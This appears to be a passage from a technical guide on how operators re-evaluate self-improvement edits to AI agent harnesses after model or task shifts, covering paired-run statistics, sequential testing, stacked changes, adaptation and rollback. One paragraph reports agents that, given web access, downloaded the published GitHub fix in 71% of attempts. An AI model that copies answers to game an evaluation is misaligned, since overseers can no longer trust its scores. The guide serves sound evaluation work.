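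For comparison, Zhang and colleagues transferred agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customized for the first two fields. That system uses a fixed procedure to decide what to change next, and its agents produced little or no improvement in mathematics grading. The original grader scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the hyperagents' advantage may have come from knowing how to fix that kind of problem.

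Hyperagents also improved on unseen tasks within each field. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark, the median score rose by 20.0 points on the 50 tasks used for development and 18.3 points on the full benchmark, most of which was new to the agents. In the robot experiment, the agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward, then were tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, a task that rewards jumping. Their test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from a reward function that directly measured height.

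These are some of the best results for carry-over to new tasks, and the starting point helps explain them. The original agent made a single call to a language model, and many of its reward functions didn't run. The hyperagents collected notes on which variables the simulator accepted and how to scale rewards. These notes help with any movement, so they remain useful when the goal changes from walking to jumping. An agent that already has this knowledge would have less to gain.

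An operator should keep separate acceptance evidence for a task agent's edits and for the procedure that produces them. The mathematics results support reusing an experienced meta agent to propose new edits in a new field, but not reusing the old edits without testing them.

### Tasks that shift and return

Tasks can also change temporarily. A telephone company might receive mostly complaints about picture messages one month and about mobile data the next. When the original mix returns, the old acceptance evidence may no longer apply, because the agent may have changed in the meantime.

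In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, Hsu and Lu (2026) studied this with a simulated telephone support agent. An optimizer repeatedly revised the agent's standing instruction over ten batches of 42 tasks, while the agent's model and tools stayed fixed. In the first two batches, 30 tasks were about picture messages, 9 about mobile data and 3 about loss of service. The next two batches swapped the picture-message and mobile-data counts, and the mix continued to alternate every two batches. The total variation distance between the two mixes was 0.5.

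The researchers compared three ways of maintaining the instruction. GRACE, their own system, stores it as a network of small rules and facts, with links showing which support or refine others. After each update, it checks the rules near the edited ones for contradictions and duplicates, then makes the corresponding edits to the text the agent reads. A second version keeps the network but omits these checks. The third, HCE, keeps the instruction as ordinary text and revises it in a single step, with a request to avoid conflicts and duplication.

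All three were tried three times on each of the same 66 separate test tasks. The table shows the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded all three times, averaged over five independent runs.

| Version | Start | After 6 batches | After 8 batches | After 10 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 9.1% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 66.1% |
| GRACE without the checks | 9.1% | 45.8% | 30.3% | 24.8% |
| HCE, ordinary text | 9.1% | 21.5% | 23.6% | 19.1% |

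In the period ending with the sixth batch, most tasks involved picture messages. Most involved mobile data in the next two batches, then picture messages again in the two after that. The version without the checks lost about 15 points when the tasks shifted to mobile data and didn't recover when they shifted back. In all five runs, its final score was lower than its score after six batches. The test tasks were the same throughout, so later updates must have undone some of the earlier improvement.

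Hsu and Lu also measured each kind of task separately. With HCE, reliable success on mobile-data tasks fell by 50 points in the first cycle of shifting away and back, and the loss persisted. With GRACE, it fell by 23 points and later recovered. They warn that this pattern is only illustrative, since it comes from one run of each version. The five repeated runs have results only for the start and after six, eight and ten batches, so those results can't confirm what happened in the first cycle.

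The experiment also doesn't show that the alternating mix caused the losses. No version went through ten batches with a constant mix, so the instruction might have deteriorated anyway as it grew. By the end, HCE's instruction was 3.5 times its original length, and GRACE's was 2.2 times. In a single run of each version, language-model judges found more contradictions in HCE's instruction than in GRACE's. GRACE also made about six model calls per update to HCE's one, and Hsu and Lu didn't test HCE with the same number of calls. All the results come from one support domain and one model.

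Even so, the experiment shows why returning to the original tasks doesn't by itself restore an old acceptance. Suppose the coding agent spends a month on data pipelines and adds an instruction to trust the output data more than the tests. When it goes back to Python repairs, the tasks again match the declaration for its rule to run the tests, but the harness doesn't because it now includes the new instruction. Operators can rely on the old evidence again if they restore the harness version they tested. Otherwise, they need to test the rule together with the new instruction.

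### General procedures and selective intervention

The TransHarness experiments offer the most direct evidence about which features help a change carry over. The method starts with a successful run and a failed run of the same task. A language model looks for the decision that separated them and proposes an intervention, which consists of a trigger that specifies when it should appear and guidance that directs the agent to examine something.

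One early intervention closely resembled the coding agent's rule. It told the agent to run the existing tests before finishing and to fix any failures. A reviewing model identified a run in which the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone. The revised guidance tells the agent to run the tests, repair failures that its own change caused and report the others. The two versions might produce the same repair on the source task, but in a repository with many old failures, the first could cause the agent to edit code unrelated to its task.

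After this review, two filters decide which interventions to keep. The first runs each trigger on recorded pairs of successful and failed runs from other tasks. It rejects triggers that activate in both runs of at least 90% of the pairs, because they are hardly selective, and triggers that activate more often in successful runs than in failed ones. In the second filter, a language model checks that the evidence supports the diagnosis, that the guidance doesn't reveal the original task's solution, and that any correction depends on a failed check or an explicit requirement.

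To find out which parts mattered, Xia and colleagues altered the finished harness and tested it again on DeepSWE:

| Version | Success rate | Rescues | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 73.2% | – | – |
| Full TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0% | 9.7% |
| Same guidance, given at the first opportunity | 72.6% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Same triggers, with a prescribed correction | 65.5% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
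| Prescribed correction, given at the first opportunity | 66.4% | 10.9% | 17.7% |
| Separate harness, built without the review | 67.3% | 9.4% | 15.3% |

Giving the guidance too early barely affected rescues, but it raised regressions enough to cancel the gain. Good timing therefore mainly protected runs that would have succeeded without the guidance. Replacing the guidance with a prescribed correction reduced rescues, increased regressions and left the agent almost 8 points below the starting harness, even though the triggers still activated in the right situations. Whether the message tells the agent what to check or what to change seems to matter more than when it appears.

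The last row is harder to interpret because the harness built without review contained 14 interventions, compared with 7 in the full version. The loss could come from the number of interventions as well as their quality. All these comparisons use one model on one benchmark.

A task from a software project called Koota shows how a general check can lead to a specific repair. After the agent's own tests passed, an intervention prompted it to compare them with the task's requirements. The agent realized it had never tested one kind of update, wrote a test for it and found a fault in how its code stored results. It then passed all 43 of the task's tests, while the starting harness passed 41. The intervention contained no information about Koota, so the agent had to get the details from the new task.

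The number of source tasks may also affect whether a change carries over. On DeepSWE, the harnesses that Xia and colleagues built from 25 and 50 tasks scored 3.2 and 2.4 points below the starting harness, while those built from 75 and 100 tasks scored 1.2 and 3.2 points above it. The 50-task harness rescued more runs than the 100-task harness (14.7% compared with 13.0%), but it also broke more (17.1% compared with 9.7%). A small set of tasks may be enough to find useful corrections but not to find where they do harm. The researchers built the 100-task harness by a somewhat different procedure, so the final improvement isn't due to the additional tasks alone. The improvement from 25 to 75 tasks doesn't have this problem, but there was only one harness of each size.

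General wording doesn't guarantee that a change will carry over. The instruction "Run the tests before finishing" isn't specific to a project or language, but it relies on the tests being a good guide to whether the work is correct. The repository harnesses that failed on command-line tasks may have contained similar assumptions about what finished work looks like. A broader rule to check the work against whatever evidence the task provides might carry over better, but it would need its own test.

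If a change has a trigger, operators can apply it to logs from the new kind of task before running any new tests, and count how often it would have activated in successful and failed runs. A check that activated mostly in failed repairs but activates in nearly every successful pipeline run no longer distinguishes failures from successes. A favourable count is only a reason to go on to a paired test.

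## Re-evaluating the change after a shift

Suppose the coding agent's operators have moved to a new model and suspended the acceptance of its rule to run the tests before finishing. To decide whether to restore it, they need results on the new model both with the rule and without it. Together with the original test, that makes four results. The figures for the new model are invented:

| | Without the rule | With the rule | Effect of the rule |
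|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 of 200 (50%) | 118 of 200 (59%) | +9 points |
| New model | 164 of 200 (82%) | 158 of 200 (79%) | −3 points |
| Effect of the new model | +32 points | +20 points | −12 points |

Operators who compare only their previous agent with their current one see a rise from 59% to 79% and miss the 3-point loss from the rule.

Differences between models can be large enough to hide almost any effect of a harness edit. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran the same unedited harness on several generations of Gemini. On held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70.2%. An operator who made that upgrade could also add a rule that lowered the score by 10 points and still see a net rise of about 42 points.

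The two results on the new model are enough to decide whether to keep the rule. The old results help explain why its effect changed, and operators can reuse them if the tasks and the grader are the same. Otherwise they have to run the old model again, which is possible only while its provider still offers it. Because the old and new gains are both uncertain, detecting a given difference between them takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a single gain of that size.

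The agents with and without the rule need the same access and limits. In early runs of a study described below, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. If only one version of an agent could do that, the comparison wouldn't show whether the rule helped. Alternating runs with and without the rule also helps, because an unannounced change by the provider then affects both equally.

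### How many runs a retest needs

A paired run is one attempt at a task with the change and one without it. Let b be the share of paired runs that the change rescues and c the share in which it causes a regression. The gain is b − c. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, operators need roughly:

paired runs = 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

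In the DeepSWE experiment, TransHarness rescued 13.0% of runs and caused regressions in 9.7%, a net gain of 3.2 points after rounding. Detecting a gain of that size takes about 1,700 independent paired runs. Xia and colleagues ran each of 113 tasks three times, for a total of 339 runs.

If those 339 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would be about −1.8 to 8.3 points. The reported interval, −2.4 to 8.8, is wider because Xia and colleagues resampled whole tasks, which allows for similar results among the three runs of a task. By this measure, the 339 runs give about as much information as 280 independent ones, and a test of that size would detect a true gain of 3.2 points only about one time in five. The three rounds gave gains of 6.2, 3.5 and 0.0 points, so an operator who ran only one could have seen a solid improvement or none.

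Adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones. By a rough estimate from the two interval widths, even unlimited repeats of the 113 tasks would give only about a 60% chance of detecting the gain, because the choice of tasks would still cause error.

The number of runs needed also depends on how many successes the change turns into failures. If the coding agent's rule turns 20 of 200 repairs from failures into successes and 2 from successes into failures, operators can detect the 9-point gain with about 110 paired runs. If it fixes 40 and breaks 22, the gain is the same but they need about 300. Halving the gain while the total number of changed outcomes stays the same quadruples the number of runs needed.

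### Differences between identical runs

Many rescues and regressions in a retest would have happened even if nobody had changed anything. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median share of tasks whose outcome flipped was 13% between identical runs and also 13% when they replaced the whole harness.

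At that rate, repeating a test of 200 repairs would flip about 26 outcomes, roughly 13 in each direction. An operator who compared two runs of the same agent would find about 13 apparent rescues and could probably invent a convincing explanation for each. Liu and Han also found that the tasks only a given harness solved differed from one run to the next.

Equal flip rates don't prove that two harnesses perform equally well, since a 13% flip rate could be 6.5% in each direction or 10% in one and 3% in the other. Liu and Han did find some real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it didn't continue responses that the output limit had cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A harness comparison made on one model can therefore give the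 wrong ranking for the next.

They estimate that a 45-task test detects a 12-point difference only about half the time, and that a 445-task test detects a 5-point difference about 80% of the time. The second estimate agrees with the formula above if about 14% of outcomes differ.

Operators can measure this noise by running the unedited agent twice under the new conditions. The extra run makes the retest 50% more expensive, but it shows how many rescues and regressions to expect from a change that does nothing. Using the 13% figure instead would be risky because it comes from hard tasks, and an agent that nearly always succeeds will have fewer flips.

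### Stopping early

A retest doesn't always need its full number of runs. *PACE* describes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test is meant for deciding whether to adopt a new edit, but it suits a suspended one just as well.

The test runs the agent with and without the change on the same task, and ignores the task if both versions succeed or both fail. If the change makes no difference on average, each version is equally likely to win each remaining task. The test starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the changed agent each time. The money grows by half if only the changed agent solves the task, and falls by half if only the unchanged agent does.

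Bets on a fair coin make no profit on average, so the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test accepts the change once the bets reach 20 units, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. The 1 in 20 limit holds however often operators check the result, whereas with an ordinary significance test, operators who check after every task and stop when the result looks good will accept too many useless changes.

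Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a change, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. With one loss, it takes ten wins. The coding agent's rule originally had 20 wins and 2 losses, so this test would have accepted it after at most 13 of those 22 tasks.

In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models revised their own instructions, mostly for school mathematics problems. Some runs began with a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. The usual rule of keeping any edit that raises the score adopted about three edits per run, but 30% to 42% of those edits brought no improvement on separate problems. *PACE* adopted only the real improvement in all five runs with each model, and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In other runs, where no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, the usual rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, while *PACE* averaged less than one.

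A simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both settings, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring real evidence, and stopping early mainly saves runs.

The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so operators who retest 30 changes that have all become useless should expect to accept up to 1.5 of them by mistake, on average. The guarantee applies only to the kind of task in the test, and it doesn't cover harms that the grader doesn't measure. It also doesn't hold if operators count three runs of one task as three independent results.

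When operators stake half the money each time, one loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the money grows in the long run only if the change wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. TransHarness won 44 of 77, or 57%. If that is its true rate, the test would probably reject it however many runs the operators added. With a stake of 14%, the best stake for that rate, reaching 20 units would take about 1,300 paired runs on average. Operators should therefore choose the stake in advance to suit the smallest gain they care about.

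The test also rejects changes when it runs out of tasks, so a rejection isn't evidence of harm. In a retest, operators can place a second set of bets on the unchanged agent. If those bets reach 20 units, the operators have good evidence that the change now makes the agent worse.

### Running fewer tests

Operators with many suspended changes may not be able to afford a full retest of each. They have two ways to run fewer tests:

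| Retest | What the operators run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the tasks, with and without the change | Anything the tasks and grader don't cover |
| Selected by dependency | Only tasks that the change could affect under the new conditions | Effects that nobody predicted |
| Regressions only | Only tasks that the agent used to solve | Whether the change still helps |

Selecting tasks by dependency is risky if it relies on a model's predictions. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports experiments in which the model that edited the harness also predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. It correctly predicted 51% of the fixes but only 11% of the regressions, about twice the rate of random guessing. A retest limited to the tasks it flagged as at risk would have missed about eight in nine regressions. Some of those were probably noise that no one could have predicted,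 so the 11% figure may understate the model's ability to predict regressions.

Logs are more useful when the change has a trigger. The check described earlier activates in 10% of runs and gains 15 points in those runs, or 1.5 points overall. If the two versions' outcomes differ in 30% of the runs where it activates, and differ by chance in 13% of the rest, a full retest takes about 5,100 paired runs, or more than 10,000 attempts. Comparing the versions in runs where the check never activates only adds noise. The operators can instead save the agent's state whenever the check is about to activate, then continue the run from there once with the check and once without it. About 105 such cases are enough, and finding them takes around 1,050 attempts, plus 105 partial ones. This method doesn't work for a standing instruction.

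Testing only for regressions suits a change that operators want to keep for other reasons, as long as it does no harm. This kind of test can't identify a rule that no longer helps. It also needs a run without the change for comparison, because random variation alone will make the agent fail some tasks it solved last time.

### When several changes are stacked

An agent that has improved itself for months may carry dozens of changes, and their effects don't simply add up. In the AHE component tests described earlier, the separate gains from the memory, tools and middleware total 11.1 points, or 8.8 after subtracting the loss from the system prompt, while the full harness gained 7.3. *Agentic Harness Engineering* concludes that stacking the components limits the gain, but the gap between 8.8 and 7.3 is little more than one task in 89. The 30 hard tasks, where the components duplicated each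 other's checks, provide better evidence of interference. The agent solved 63.3% of them with the memory alone and 53.3% with everything installed.

Xia and colleagues show that the total gain of a stack equals the sum of what each change adds to those before it. A change's value can therefore depend on its position, which is why they evaluate the whole stack. Operators can't test every combination, since 30 changes can be combined in more than a billion ways. A more practical approach is to compare the full agent with the original baseline, then remove one suspended change at a time.

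Removing changes one at a time can make useful changes look useless. Suppose two rules both make the agent run the tests, and either one alone gains 9 points. Removing either has no effect, because the agent still runs the tests under the other rule. An operator who then deleted both would lose all 9 points. Operators therefore need to test the remaining changes again after each removal. If two changes seem to overlap, operators can test all four combinations.

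Replacing a change with an equivalent one can also disrupt other changes that work with it. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied skills that consist of learned numbers placed before a model's input. The researchers trained some of these skills to work with particular partners, then replaced each partner with a separately trained version of the same operation that was at least 90% accurate on its own. Median accuracy on the combined task fell from 98.0% to 12.7% on one small Qwen model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on another. Repairing a combination sometimes damaged the original skill.

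Written instructions are probably less fragile. When the researchers described similar skills in ordinary documents for a 7-billion-parameter model, 17 of 29 pairs of skills worked about as well together as in two separate steps. The other 12 did not, so it is still worth testing a reworded rule together with the rules around it.

### Keep, narrow, adapt or remove

If the retest confirms a gain, the operators can keep the change. Liu and colleagues likewise count checking an agent and leaving it unmodified as a valid outcome of their procedure. The operators still need to update the figures in the scope declaration, for example by changing the rule's stated gain from 9 points to 4.

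If the change helps with some tasks and hurts with others, the operators can narrow it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, describe a system that does this automatically. Before the agent attempts a task, a reviewing model turns the request into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. After the run, it marks each one as met or not. The system then compares two versions of the harness on the same tasks and gives each requirement a priority:

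priority = drop since the previous version + current failure rate

With one run per version, a requirement that the latest edit broke scores 2, one that the agent has never met scores 1, and one that it now meets scores 0. The next edits therefore try to fix what the latest edit broke first. If a rule causes an isolated failure, the system adds a condition that limits when the rule applies. A gate accepts an edit only if its gains outweigh its regressions, and the system records rejected edits so it doesn't propose them again.

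Liu and colleagues cite GUARD's results on 236 test tasks in five fields. The original harness scored 65.81%, GUARD scored 66.46%, and a version that adopted each round's best candidate without the gate scored 56.11%. The gate prevented a loss of almost 10 points, but GUARD beat the original harness by less than one point, which is well within the noise for a test of this size. Zhang and colleagues also report that GUARD avoided harm to later tasks on one benchmark partly because the gate stopped accepting edits. GUARD's guarantee covers only the reviewing model's own scores on the tasks it checked, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the reviewing model fails to detect.

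If the operators retest a rule on ten kinds of task and keep it only for those where the score rose, some of the apparent gains will be luck. The narrowed rule is a new change, so they should test it on fresh tasks.

If the rule does harm or adds nothing, the operators should remove it. Many retests of small gains will end without a clear answer, because few teams have the resources for 1,700 paired runs. In that case, the rule's overhead and risks matter more than its estimated benefit. A short instruction in a sandbox may be worth keeping, but a rule that doubles the length of each run or could damage live data is not worth keeping.

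### Adapting a change instead of starting again

A change that no longer works may still contain a good idea. In the VERSE experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues gave ten harnesses two more rounds of development after moving them to a new model, which produced mixed results on the GitHub issues:

| New model | Starting harness | Average of ten evolved harnesses after two more rounds | Harnesses above the starting score |
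|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 13.9% | 17.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.1% | 26.6% | 2 |

On DeepSeek, the average barely changed after the extra rounds. The two successes were related harnesses that reached 31.2% and 33.0%. On Terminal-Bench, both models' averages after two rounds were within about a point of the starting harness.

Wang and colleagues note that the best adapted harness beat the best one developed from scratch on each model. That comparison favours adaptation, because they had ten adapted harnesses and only two developed from scratch. It is fairer to compare the two approaches using the same optimizer on the same model. Across two optimizers and two models, adaptation won in three of the four cases, but each case is a single run, so this is weak evidence for trying adaptation before developing from scratch.

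More rounds can also undo progress. On Qwen, the harness from AHE scored 12.0% at first, 18.5% after one round and 9.9% after two. Operators should therefore keep the version that scores best on separate validation tasks, even if it isn't the latest.

In a November 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues argue that adaptation often fails because the optimizer inherits the edits without the reasons for them. For each edit, their Self-Improvement Memory records the problem behind it, why the optimizer chose it, which tasks it was supposed to fix, what happened, and the model and benchmark used. The optimizer reads this record when it decides which edits to keep, revise, replace or remove.

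In one study, researchers evolved harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5 and moved them to Gemini 3.8 Flash in four fields. In each field, the inherited harness initially scored lower than the unedited one. On office tasks, it scored 68.41, compared with 73.89 for the unedited harness. After ten more rounds, it reached 84.75 with the memory but 73.42 without it. In three of the four fields, adapting the old harness without the memory worked less well than starting again from the unedited harness.

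These are single runs. Another comparison by Yu and colleagues, in which the tasks changed but the model stayed the same, provides stronger evidence. They evolved ten harnesses separately on one coding benchmark, then continued evolving each on a newer one, once with the memory and once without it. The average score rose from 18.36 to 21.70 with the memory and to 19.33 without it. The memory helped in nine of the ten cases, with an average advantage of 2.36 points (95% interval: 1.05 to 3.68).

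Giving the optimizer only a list of past problems, without the edits and their results, was not enough to provide this benefit. The optimizer then did better than with no memory in some settings and worse in others.

One inherited edit stopped the agent from finishing until it had checked its work. With the memory, the optimizer identified the purpose of this check and extended it to test whether a solution was the best available, as the new tasks required. Without the memory, the optimizer made the check stricter, twice had to fix cases where the agent could no longer finish, and then misidentified the check as one of its own edits.

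The researchers also passed one harness and its memory through successive Gemini models, adapting it each time. The table shows success rates on held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Model | Unedited harness | Improved from scratch | Inherited and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% |

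Inheriting the old harness and improving one from scratch both beat the unedited harness every time, but inheriting did better than starting from scratch only twice. The harnesses improved from scratch also had no memory, so the table doesn't show whether the advantage came from the old harness or from the record that came with it.

The easiest step for operators is to store the reason for each change, and its predicted and measured results, with its scope declaration. An adapted change still needs its own acceptance test, ideally one that compares an agent using it with an agent using the old version and an agent using neither.

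### What to run in the meantime

The agent usually has to keep working during a retest. If the old model is still available, the safest choice is to keep using it, since the operators have tested the change with that model. The same applies to an old tool version or a narrower set of permissions.

When operators can't delay the shift, switching off the suspended change can make the agent perform worse. An operator who removed the editor tool from the VERSE experiments after moving to Qwen3-Coder-480B would have lost about 7 points. On Gemini, however, removing all the edits developed with Opus would have raised the score on office tasks by more than 5 points. The operators would have had no evidence for either decision until they tested the agent with and without the changes.

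Rolling back, or returning the whole agent to an older version, has the same weakness because it restores the old files but not the conditions in which they worked. Last spring's version of the coding agent has a good record, but with last spring's model. It may call a test command that no longer exists, or lack a later fix that the new model needs.

Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the fallback in regular use. For example, they could give a version without the change 5% of ordinary tasks, limited to those where a slightly worse result would do no damage. Those runs would show whether the fallback still works and supply part of the data for the next retest.

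A rollback can also fail because it doesn't undo everything the change did. If an agent's new tool has converted records to a different format, deleting the tool doesn't convert them back. AHE stores each edit in a version history, so it can reverse changes to the harness file by file, but that history doesn't cover a database or an outside service.

*EvoUndo* shows how difficult such reversals can be. Conventional repair methods recovered none of the 197 changes that had failed the paper's test, not even the 48 that the original recovery operations could have reversed. When the researchers told the agent exactly which parts of the system's state to restore, it recovered 38 of those 48.

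The best time to record what a change alters and how to undo it is when the agent makes the change. Operators can then test the reversal on a copy of the current system before each planned shift, while they still have a working agent to return to.
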